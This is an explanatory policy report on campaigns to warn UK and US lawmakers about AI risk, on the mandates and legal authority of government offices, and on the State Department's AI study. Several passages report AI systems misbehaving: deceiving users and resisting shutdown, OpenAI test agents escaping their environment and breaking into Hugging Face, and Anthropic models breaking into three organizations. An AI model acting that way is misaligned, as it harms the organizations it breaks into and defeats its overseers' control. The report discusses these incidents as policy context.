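García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the lawmakers she met in the first months were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used ChatGPT for small tasks such as help with a speech. One staff member told her it was only good for chicken recipes. Hardly anyone in these offices had time to study AI, because an MP usually has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Lawmakers were surprised to hear that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut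 down, no engineer has programmed it to do so.

People in these offices had often not heard the warning or not understood it, so they could not yet ask whose job it was to respond. ControlAI's American staff found similar gaps, and they mostly met with assistants. By lgonza's count, they had briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff in more than 90 offices, over about nine months.

The lawmakers' doubts were mostly about people and institutions. Some suspected that technology executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez answered that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, were giving the same warning, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. One lawmaker was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous. Others asked how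 governments that could not keep videos of suicides off the internet could control something much more powerful, a doubt that even someone who fully believed the warning could share.

She also found that the messenger mattered. When she said herself that AI could cause extinction, lawmakers asked her to prove it, but when she began with the list of scientists and executives who had said so, they read the names and wanted to know why those people were worried. This fits the idea that distrust of campaigners is an obstacle, although she was reporting an impression and had not tested the two openings against each other.

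Lawmakers wanted somewhere to ask basic questions, press articles to take away, and something to do. One interrupted García Martínez to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She conceded that a lawmaker acting alone is not in control, and began to raise practical next steps earlier in her meetings. These included making introductions, hosting events and asking questions in Parliament. A backbencher can do all of these, but none of them restricts an AI company.

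These accounts don't show that a briefing converts half of all politicians. García Martínez at first sought out people interested in AI, and when she later wrote to everyone, the success rates left out those who didn't reply. The rates also have no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of asking for a signature. ControlAI could measure the difference by choosing at random which willing lawmakers to brief first, and asking all of them to sign on the same day.

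### What followed in Britain

Parliament began to discuss the subject. Andrea credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords, one of them on an international moratorium, and with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament where Andrea and a colleague testified. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help.

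Sobel went further on 8 September with a bill to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation* (2026) describes the bill, which ControlAI wrote, as covering any AI system able to seriously damage national security by subverting or displacing human authorities. The bill would also have the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such systems. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members seldom become law because Parliament gives them little time.

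The government's update on AI policy that September listed no bill on frontier AI. In early December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham wanted countries to agree on common principles before Britain legislated, and that he had given no timetable for a law. Two years of briefings had not produced the binding regulation the campaign had called for in its statement.

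The briefings may have contributed to a narrower measure, a clause that the government itself added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticized the clause for giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalize those that refused. A developer could fall under the bill if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. The bill had not passed by the end of November, and Burnham acknowledged that it did not fully address the wider problems of AI.

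Sobel had proposed emergency powers in the same bill seven months before the government's clause, so the campaign can claim some influence on it. But between the two, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. These incidents were a much more prominent warning than the briefings, and after them any government might have wanted more power over AI companies anyway.

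A briefing from within government had a more visible effect. In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes him telling MPs that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. On 30 November Burnham published the letter and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

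Again, the warning coincided with another event. A cyberattack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. A commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks* (2026) thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to make him seriously concerned. Still, the institute's letter went to someone who could set up a committee the same day, whereas ControlAI mostly spoke to backbenchers. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies, so the count does not prove undue influence, but it suggests that ControlAI was briefing the people it could reach.

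Enough support in Parliament can lead to legislation. lgonza's comparison includes the Big Ask, a campaign Friends of the Earth launched in 2005 for a binding law on climate change. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, or 64 percent of the House of Commons, signed a motion in support. A climate bill entered the government's programme 18 months after the launch and became law in 2008. Most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, and signing a motion is a weak commitment. Even so, the Big Ask had the support of about nine times as many MPs as ControlAI had by May 2026, and far more voters had written to their MPs.

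### Congress in 2026

Many members of Congress were alarmed about AI before 2026. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing in June 2025 at which Representative Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention. At the time, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reproduces an account of a roundtable that a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held on 16 April 2026 with executives, academics and policy specialists. Anthropic had recently announced that it was limiting access to its Mythos model because the model appeared able to break into important institutions. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder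 of the think tank where Omaar worked, did not think AI would kill everyone but wanted the federal government to pay for serious safety research. Mark Beall, an author of Gladstone's report, warned that the country could lose its lead if Congress failed to act on national security.

The members, however, raised a range of concerns: pornographic deepfakes, federal employees who gave chatbots sensitive data, electricity use, and the possibility that a military AI system would refuse to kill on moral grounds. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. Congress was also debating surveillance powers, a war with Iran and the budget of the Department of Homeland Security that day. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place. Worrying about everything to do with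 AI may not bring an official any closer to a particular decision.

In July, after the Hugging Face incident, Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Lieu's office, explains that regulators could respond to a threat in stages, from slowing a model to shutting it down completely, and that companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. ControlAI and Beall's organization, the AI Policy Network, supported the bill. Like Sobel's amendment in Britain, the bill gave concerned legislators a specific measure to vote for.

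Senator Bernie Sanders invited members of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the planned speakers as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that because this was a briefing rather than a hearing, nobody testified under oath or kept an official record. The public knows only what participants told reporters afterwards.

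Hinton told them that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Most of the warnings in Gladstone's report gave no such timeframe. He also called the Hugging Face incident a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI was now designing better AI, which would get out of control unless people slowed it down.

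Nearly everyone who attended the briefing was a Democrat. SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), relaying NBC News, reported that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican, while Republicans controlled both chambers. Senator Elizabeth Warren said afterward that people had only the last few minutes left to gain meaningful control over AI agents. Kennedy argued that even a 1 percent chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species was enough to take the danger seriously, but said he did not think Congress was ready to try for a global solution.

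What happened in Congress around that time supports him:

- Kennedy had his own kill switch bill, and asked the Senate to pass it quickly by unanimous consent. A single objection is enough to block such a request, and Senator Rand Paul objected.
- House Speaker Mike Johnson favoured safeguards but thought that companies, not Congress, should be responsible for safety. WVIA's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) quotes him as warning that if Congress rushed to regulate, the country would "lose the race to China".
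- Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee responsible, hoped to take up a bill on catastrophic risks. He said it was still unclear whether the two parties could agree.
- On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it long odds.

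The House left for the midterm elections soon after the briefing. Lieu hoped for a vote on his bill after the elections, before the new members took their seats. As of early December, there were no reports that Congress had passed Lieu's, Kennedy's or Sanders's bill.

Kennedy accepted the argument, wrote a bill and tried to pass it, so disbelief on his part cannot explain why it did not pass. One colleague blocked it. Senate rules would still have allowed the bill to proceed more slowly, but only if Senate leaders had given it time. The briefing cannot have changed the minds of the Republicans who did not attend. It mostly reached people in the minority who were already inclined to act.

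### Experiments on informing officials

Researchers can test whether information changes officials' behaviour by choosing at random which officials receive it and comparing their behaviour with that of the others. This comparison shows what would have happened without the information, which can't be learned from a campaign alone.

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank that focuses on AI to email 7,355 US state legislators. Some messages offered expert information about AI, some told a story about it, and a comparison group received only basic information about the think tank. The researchers measured whether legislators' offices engaged with the material, for instance by clicking on a link. Expert information and stories each raised engagement by roughly 30 percent over the comparison message, and neither was clearly more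 effective.

That increase is relative, so if one office in twenty would have clicked on the plain message, about one in fifteen would have clicked on the others. The result is good evidence that information from an outside group can get some attention from legislators who did not ask for it. But a click takes a few seconds, is often made by an assistant, and does not commit the legislator to supporting a bill.

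The best evidence on policy effects comes from local government in Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that together covered 2,150 municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs in response. They valued studies with larger samples more but did not distinguish between research from rich and poor countries.

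The second experiment tested whether mayors act on evidence. The researchers told a random group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Informing a mayor made the municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. That is a large effect for a short presentation, but most of the mayors did what they would have done anyway.

Reminder letters are close to an ideal case. They are cheap, a mayor can order them, and they bring in money within months. They don't hurt any company, and researchers had already tested them in other places. A rule for frontier AI has none of these advantages, and nobody can run a trial to measure how often it prevents a catastrophe.

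Governments often don't adopt even cheap measures backed by local evidence. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) is an observational follow-up of 73 randomized trials that 30 US cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to the way governments communicate with residents. The cities adopted the tested version in only 27 percent of cases, even though they had run the trials themselves and so did not lack information or have to rely on outsiders' evidence.

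Which versions a city kept depended much more on whether it had already been sending that letter or message than on the strength of the evidence, which was not a strong predictor. Cities adopted the tested change in about 67 percent of cases when it altered an existing communication, and in about 12 percent when the communication was new. DellaVigna and his colleagues attribute this to organizational inertia, because someone has to take on a new mailing every year, while an improved sentence in an existing letter goes out with no extra work.

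Britain's handling of AI in 2026 looks similar. Ministers rejected Sobel's separate bill and put off one of their own, but they added powers over AI companies to a cybersecurity bill already in Parliament. A statute and a council's letters are only loosely comparable, and the government had other reasons for its choice. Still, experts who want action may do better to look for a law or procedure officials are already working on than to ask for a new one.

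The experiments and campaigns suggest that information alone can interest officials, change what they believe or will say in public, and sometimes persuade them to adopt a cheap measure that they have the power to carry out themselves. None of the experiments tested a warning about an uncertain catastrophe or asked officials for something expensive, so they cannot show that information would fail in those cases. The campaigns did both, but they had no comparison group, and cyberattacks and elections during the campaigns could have had the same effects.

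A mayor who learned about reminder letters could send them, but the lawmaker who asked García Martínez what to do, and Kennedy after Hinton's briefing, could only try to persuade others to act.

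## Mandate, legal authority and capacity

A mandate is an assigned responsibility, legal authority is the legal power to make others comply, and capacity is the staff, expertise, money and access an office needs to fulfil its mandate or use its authority. The Brazilian mayors who sent reminder letters had all three. They ran the governments that collected local taxes, had the legal power to demand payment, and employed people who could print and post the letters. Officials who hear a warning about AI usually lack at least one of the three.

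Suppose a company is about to release a model that experts consider dangerous. The office with the mandate is responsible for watching the release, and legislators will summon it if the release goes badly. Only an office with legal authority can force an unwilling company to delay. Neither office can judge the experts' warnings without capacity, meaning people who understand the model and can get access to it.

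### One without the others

The White House science office where Dean Ball worked has a mandate to advise the president on technology but no formal power over agencies, and CAISI tests models only when their developers agree. An agency can also have the capacity to do something without the authority to do it. *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy* (Ellison, 1995) describes how the Reclamation Act of 1902 set up a federal service to develop water for irrigation but gave it no authority over flood control. The service's engineers presumably had the skills to build dams for either purpose.

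For about nine months from September 2019, the Federal Election Commission had too few members to hold a valid vote, although it was still responsible for enforcing campaign finance law and the law still let it impose penalties.

Legal authority without a clear mandate is harder to notice, because people rarely ask about a power that isn't being used. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Seven weeks later, five senators wrote to the administration to ask which legal authorities it meant to use for such restrictions (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They also named seven bodies that might have a role and asked which agencies and officials were responsible for evaluating the risk and making the decisions, which was apparently unclear to them even after the government had used the power.

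### How governments create and revoke mandates

Internal charters are the easiest mandates to revoke. A department head can create a task force by memo and close it the same way, perhaps without telling anyone outside the department. In June 2025, the Commerce Secretary renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI and changed its priorities without a vote in Congress.

An executive order directs the agencies under the president until that president or a later one withdraws it. President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office. A president also cannot use an order to give an agency power over companies that neither Congress nor the Constitution has granted. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models provides for a review before release, but companies may decline to take part.

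A mandate in a statute lasts longest, since repealing it normally takes a vote of both chambers and the president's signature. The service that Congress authorized in 1902 still exists as the Bureau of Reclamation. But Congress can stop funding the work without repealing the statute, or a president can leave the senior posts empty. The same durability makes a badly worded mandate hard to correct. Supporters of a mandate may reasonably accept an executive order while a sympathetic president is in office and keep asking Congress for a law.

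### Lesser powers

An office that cannot give orders to companies may still influence other officials. If it chairs an interagency group, it decides what to discuss, whom to invite and how to record what the group agreed. The other agencies can ignore the result unless somebody above them insists on it. Chairing therefore helps most with getting a warning onto the agenda.

When an office has the right to clear documents, other offices need its approval before they publish a report, send testimony to Congress or issue a rule. The clearing office can demand changes or hold the draft. This power can change or block a bad policy, but it is useless when nobody is writing a policy.

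A budget line is money the legislature sets aside for a named purpose. Ellison distinguishes an agency's legal freedom from its fiscal freedom and gives the example of the Los Angeles Board of Water Commissioners. The board's revenues go into a water fund instead of the city's general fund, and it can spend them without asking the mayor or the council. An AI team with no budget line depends on whatever its department can spare, and the department may want the same staff for something else.

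A right to information may cover other agencies' files or companies' test results. If it binds companies, it is already a limited form of legal authority, though it leaves them free to release their models. Downs (1964) argued in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* that officials distort what they report to their superiors, and that the distortion often grows with each level of the hierarchy. If each of five levels left out a tenth of the bad news it received, the person at the top would hear about 59 percent of it. Downs concluded that senior officials need extra channels that bypass the hierarchy, even though these look wasteful. For AI, a right to information is probably the most useful of these lesser powers, because companies hold so much of the evidence.

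### Why offices guard some tasks and refuse others

"Where you stand depends on where you sit" is a saying of Rufus Miles, who supervised a branch of the federal Bureau of the Budget in the late 1940s. He meant that officials' opinions on an issue follow from the position they hold, an idea he admitted was as old as Plato. The saying predicts that officials will see a problem from their own office's point of view, but not whether they will want to take it on.

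In the model that the economist William Niskanen published in full in 1971, bureaucrats always try to enlarge their budgets. *Bureaucratic politics*, a glossary entry from Auburn University, similarly describes agencies as lobbying for wider responsibilities to get more money and staff. If agencies wanted only money and staff, their offices would compete for any warning that came with funding.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson disagreed, arguing that agencies want autonomy, meaning undisputed jurisdiction over their own area, more than they want money or new powers. Ellison retells two of his examples. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement because undercover work among criminals would expose his agents to corruption and scandal. The Department of Agriculture saw farming as its job and kept trying to hand the food stamp programme to another department. davekasten, a policy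 consultant who reviewed Wilson's *Bureaucracy*, notes that food stamps made up two-thirds of Agriculture's budget, which is very hard to reconcile with Niskanen's model.

Officials may also do an unwelcome task badly. Staff at the Social Security Administration were so committed to sending pensioners their cheques that they cheered when the agency extended its opening hours to nights and weekends. Then Congress asked them to administer disability benefits, which meant deciding whether each applicant was disabled. According to davekasten's account of Wilson, they missed deadlines, morale collapsed and the agency had long conflicts with Congress.

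Downs expected bureaus to guard and expand a "territory" of policy, and he thought this could be rational, since other agencies' uncoordinated decisions can upset a bureau's work. But he also expected bureaus to avoid fights over territory by keeping their policies too narrow or by ignoring one another. He wrote that some tasks fall to no bureau because they would require staff to agree more deeply than recruitment and training can ensure. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) draws on Wilson to make a related point, that front-line staff, managers and executives have different incentives, which leaves some problems with no one to handle them.

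On Wilson's account, managing AI risk is an unattractive task for an agency. Nearly every agency can claim a part in it, so any that takes it on will have rivals, and preventing a rare catastrophe produces few visible results. Agencies will probably accept the parts that resemble their existing work. A cybersecurity agency, for example, has good reason to study AI systems that write malicious software. But no agency has a long-established routine for dealing with loss of control over AI, so each can honestly regard it as a distraction.

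### A decision rule

The earlier formula for blame left out the public's losses and how much of the harm an office could prevent. With both included, an official acts if

p × r × L × s > c

where p is the chance that the warning is right, r is the share of the harm that the office could prevent, L is the size of the loss, s is the share of credit or blame that falls on the official, and c is what acting costs the official personally. The numbers below are invented. They set L at 1,000,000 units and c at 20.

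| Situation | p | r | s | p × r × L × s | Does the official act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 | No |
| With a mandate | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | No |
| With legal authority | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10 | No |
| With proof that the warning is right | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | No |
| With a mandate and legal authority | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | Yes |

A mandate raises s, because people know whom to blame or thank. Legal authority raises r, because an office that can stop a dangerous release can prevent more harm than one that can only write about it. Capacity also affects r, since an office with nobody to enforce its orders prevents very little harm. In this example, an official who was certain of catastrophe would still do nothing without more power or more responsibility. If c were 5, any one of the three changes would be enough.

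Neither a mandate nor legal authority raises p, because an office's duties don't affect whether the experts are right. An office with a mandate may study the danger and change its estimate, but it should not expect the estimate to rise. Suppose the estimate starts at 10 percent, and a study has a one in five chance of raising it to 42 percent and a four in five chance of lowering it to 2 percent. The average is still 10 percent. The study is valuable because it lets the office reserve expensive precautions for the case where the estimate rises.

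Raising s is harder than it looks in the table. Police chiefs have a mandate to reduce crime, but *Wilson on Bureaucracy* (2013), a blog review, quotes Wilson's observation that they rarely lose their jobs because crime has gone up and easily lose them if an officer beats a prisoner. When a goal is vague or progress is hard to measure, superiors judge people on whether they followed procedures. An official with a mandate for AI risk could therefore avoid blame by holding every required meeting and filing every report, even as the danger grew. A mandate can also raise c, since a false alarm is more embarrassing for the person whose job was to get it right.

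The formula describes self-interest, so it understates what conscientious officials will do. Downs called the most public-spirited type "statesmen", though he thought even they enjoyed power and prestige. He contrasted them with "conservers", who mainly want security and convenience and so oppose change. The same mandate could have very different results depending on which type of official receives it.

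### The argument for mandates, and the objections

The argument begins with the claim that some officials already find the warnings credible enough to justify a precaution. Some officials may agree only out of politeness, or may think the precaution is too expensive. Senator Kennedy's and Representative Lieu's bills are good evidence that some legislators believe the warnings. The evidence about agency officials is weaker, and a mandate will have little effect on those who privately think the risk is close to zero.

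The next claim is that these officials fail to act because no office is responsible. But legislators sometimes leave a matter unassigned deliberately, because they don't want the government to interfere, and creating a mandate then requires winning the political argument they have been avoiding. Officials may also lack the power to act. An office with a mandate but no authority may become only the place where other departments send people who bring warnings.

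Supporters then have to show that naming an office makes its officials answerable, and Wilson's police chiefs are a reason to doubt that it does. Other offices may also disengage. If ten offices each do a little about a danger and the government puts one in charge, the other nine can say, with better justification than before, that it isn't their job. This matters little if one office can handle the problem alone, but AI risk may need people who understand export law, software security and biology, and few offices employ all of them.

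An answerable office must also pay attention to the right danger. Its mandate can narrow what staff notice, because they look for the harms named in their instructions. If a charter mentioned only chemical, biological and cyber attacks, an official would have trouble justifying months spent on loss of control. Existing habits narrow attention further. Ellison cites a study of the Army Corps of Engineers after Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. The Corps adopted environmental goals, reorganized, reported on its new work and let citizens take part in decisions. It became more careful about the environment, but its central task was still to develop water resources, and at best it delayed or modified new projects.

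davekasten concludes from Wilson that a government facing a new threat, such as superintelligent programs, may do better to create an agency whose staff want the job. He admits that he doesn't know how to persuade Congress to create one. A new agency would also start with little capacity, while an existing department has staff and contacts on the first day.

The last claim is that the office's precautions will be worth their cost. An office whose budget depends on a threat has a reason to exaggerate it. Ellison thought the Los Angeles water department would probably never tell residents that their existing supplies were adequate, because its job implied constant expansion. The Corps of Engineers won a project on California's Kings River by emphasizing its flood-control benefits, although the project was clearly meant to irrigate farms.

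Even an honest office may take precautions whose costs exceed their benefits. In the last row of the table, the expected benefit to the public is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 units. If the precaution cost companies and their customers 50,000, the official would still take it because they bear only 20 of that cost. A government could reduce this problem by having one body estimate the danger and another decide on restrictions. But then people who understand the risk would again have to persuade people who have the power to act.

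These objections weaken the claim that a mandate will make a government act wisely. They count less against the narrower claim that a mandate helps when officials already believe a warning, the office has or can get the power it needs, and someone outside the office checks its results.

### The limits on stretching old statutes to AI

American agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, apart from a few that the Constitution gives the president. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed current statutes in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* and found some that might achieve part of what a system for tracking and licensing frontier models would do, though they thought a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. In May 2026, when the Trump administration was reportedly planning to vet models before release, Rozenshtein, Frazier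 and Ball (2026) discussed in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* why the executive branch lacked clear legal authority to make such vetting mandatory.

An agency can try to apply an old law to a new problem, but two recent rulings have made this riskier. The first is the U.S. Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits for existing power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had used that provision only a handful of times since 1970, always to make individual plants run more cleanly. In 2015 it decided that the best system included moving electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar. It projected that coal's share of American electricity would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030.

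The Court ruled against the EPA by six votes to three. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must point to "clear congressional authorization". The Court held that a vague word such as "system" was not enough. The majority was suspicious because the EPA had found a sweeping power in an old and rarely used provision, because Congress had repeatedly rejected a similar programme, and because the agency had admitted that running the electricity grid was outside its traditional expertise.

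An agency that used an old defence or trade statute to license every frontier model would probably face similar objections. Congress has considered but not passed bills on testing and shutting down AI systems, which would make a court more suspicious of an agency that imposed the same measures by rule. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* compares the doctrine to a "shark in the water". A requirement to report test results would be easier to defend because it would burden companies much less. Nobody can be sure which requirements a court would reject. A Cato Institute essay, *West Virginia v. EPA*, criticizes the Court for giving lower courts little guidance on what makes a question major.

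Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress grants agencies broad powers so that they can respond to large problems it did not foresee. AI is a good example of such a problem. The majority answered that elected legislators should make decisions of this size, and that an agency should not adopt a policy those legislators have rejected. People who fear a sudden danger more than an overreaching agency will prefer Kagan's view.

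In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine. Under that doctrine, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains, courts had to accept an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* identifies the ruling's main premise as the idea that every statute has a single best meaning, however obscure.

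Suppose a safety law covers "consumer products" and does not mention downloadable AI models. Under *Chevron*, an agency could have regulated those models if its reading of "products" was reasonable. After *Loper Bright*, it must persuade a judge that its reading is the best one. If the rule would transform the industry, the major questions doctrine may require the agency to show that Congress clearly meant to allow it.

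These rulings also make it harder to keep rules up to date. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that both doctrines may stop agencies from quickly revising a legal definition of the most advanced systems. A threshold based on training cost can become obsolete within months, as DeepSeek's model showed. Congress can make updates easier by stating in the law that an agency may change the threshold. The Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that the best reading of a statute may be that it gives an agency discretion, although judges will still decide how far that discretion extends (passage reproduced in Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron*). Licensing laws could face a separate First Amendment challenge if courts treat models or their output as speech.

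Emergency powers may not avoid these limits. On 20 February 2026 the Court held that the president's power to "regulate" imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not include imposing tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026). SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts also rejected the argument that emergencies and foreign affairs are exempt from the major questions doctrine. However, only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, and Dorsey & Whitney's *Feb 20 Supreme Court Update* notes that it sets no precedent. Courts could still review an AI order less strictly if it relied on national security.

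The federal government's plans for AI rely heavily on old statutes. *Constitutional Collision*, an analysis of the 2026 National AI Framework by the law firm MBHB, explains that the framework rejects a new rulemaking body for AI and leaves each sector to its existing regulators. This may work well when a lender uses AI to assess mortgages, because a regulator already has power over mortgages. It is much less suited to loss of control over AI systems, which does not belong to any one sector.

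A court can strike down an order only if someone sues, and companies that depend on the government's goodwill may prefer to comply. The five senators asked what legal authority officials had for the changes to models they had requested, even informally, under the threat of export controls. Officials can therefore get immediate results with doubtful authority, but when they plan a lasting rule they have to allow for the chance of losing in court. If a rule would prevent 10 percent of the harm and has a 30 percent chance of surviving, its expected r is only 3 percent, unless it does most of its good before a judge rules. The president can raise s for the officials concerned by assigning them the problem in an executive order, but raising r by giving them a new power over AI companies will usually take an act of Congress.

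## The State Department's nonproliferation bureau and the AI report it commissioned

Until July 2025, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation worked to limit the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In October 2022 it invited outside organizations to study the dangers of advanced AI, and Gladstone AI won the award. The bureau could fund the study because its mandate was close enough to the subject, but it had almost no legal authority over American AI companies.

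### From the briefings to the study

Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded an AI company in 2016. In *Avoiding extinction*, a 2024 GZERO Media interview, Jeremie Harris said that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, prompted them to start briefing government officials. The brothers thought the principle behind GPT-3 would keep working at larger scales and that AI would soon improve much faster. They briefed people from cabinet secretaries down to working-level staff. By their account, many of these officials agreed with them but said another department was responsible.

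Their search for a part of the government responsible for AI risks ended in late 2021, but they have given two explanations for why. According to the one TIME reported, teams in the bureau already had an interagency mandate for emerging technologies and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that they "happened upon" a team that recognized how important larger models would be, which credits the people in the bureau rather than its responsibilities.

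The bureau probably had no clear responsibility for AI at that point. According to TIME, the study could inform a decision on whether to add AI to the risks the bureau monitored, which implies that AI was not yet one of them. The bureau's job was probably broad enough that staff who took AI seriously could spend a little money on it without asking for a new mandate.

In an effort that took most of a year, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who was then Gladstone's chief executive, briefed the State Department's nonproliferation bureau. On 26 October 2022, the bureau published a call for proposals, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022). It wanted an assessment of the proliferation and security risks of advanced AI, particularly during research and development. It also asked applicants to cover accidental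 harms, including "misalignment", in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers intended. The call therefore covered loss of control as well as weapons. Applications closed on 28 November, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The bureau offered a cooperative agreement, a type of grant under which the agency takes part in the work, though press accounts call it a contract. It planned a single award of up to $250,000. By comparison, the State Department's *Countering Proliferator State Advanced Conventional Weapons Proliferation*, a funding call from the same bureau with a January 2025 deadline, offered $17 million for about a dozen projects. The bureau could have spent $250,000 on the AI report without being convinced that its findings would matter.

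The department ordered a second study in the same month. It asked its International Security Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, how AI and related technologies would affect arms control, nonproliferation and the verification of agreements. The board's 68-page report came out in November 2023, three months before Gladstone finished. Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) quotes the board's warning that AI "is likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development." The board also thought AI could help the United States detect hostile nuclear programmes early. The department later described Gladstone's work as one of many sources, and the board's report was another. The two studies agreed on biological and chemical weapons.

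### What the bureau could and could not do

Several laws let the United States penalize foreigners who help others obtain weapons of mass destruction, and the bureau did much of the State Department's work applying them. The Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act, for example, covers foreign people and companies that trade certain weapons-related goods with those three countries. These laws don't make it an offence for an American company to train a powerful AI model.

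The bureau also had diplomatic and administrative tools. In testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control and international security, described how the bureau's successor uses them (DiNanno, 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). The successor's staff ask other governments to stop suspicious shipments, and had made over 100 such requests about parts and materials for missiles. They help vet visa applicants who might be seeking sensitive technology, and the number of refusals more than doubled in 2025. They also work on export controls and screening foreign investment in American technology companies.

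Most of these tools could help prevent the theft or spread of AI. A visa refusal might keep a spy out of an American laboratory, and investment screening might stop a foreign government from buying into one. But the tools all concern foreigners or things that cross a border. If an American company built a dangerous model at home and released it to American customers, the bureau could not order the company to stop, demand its test results or fine it.

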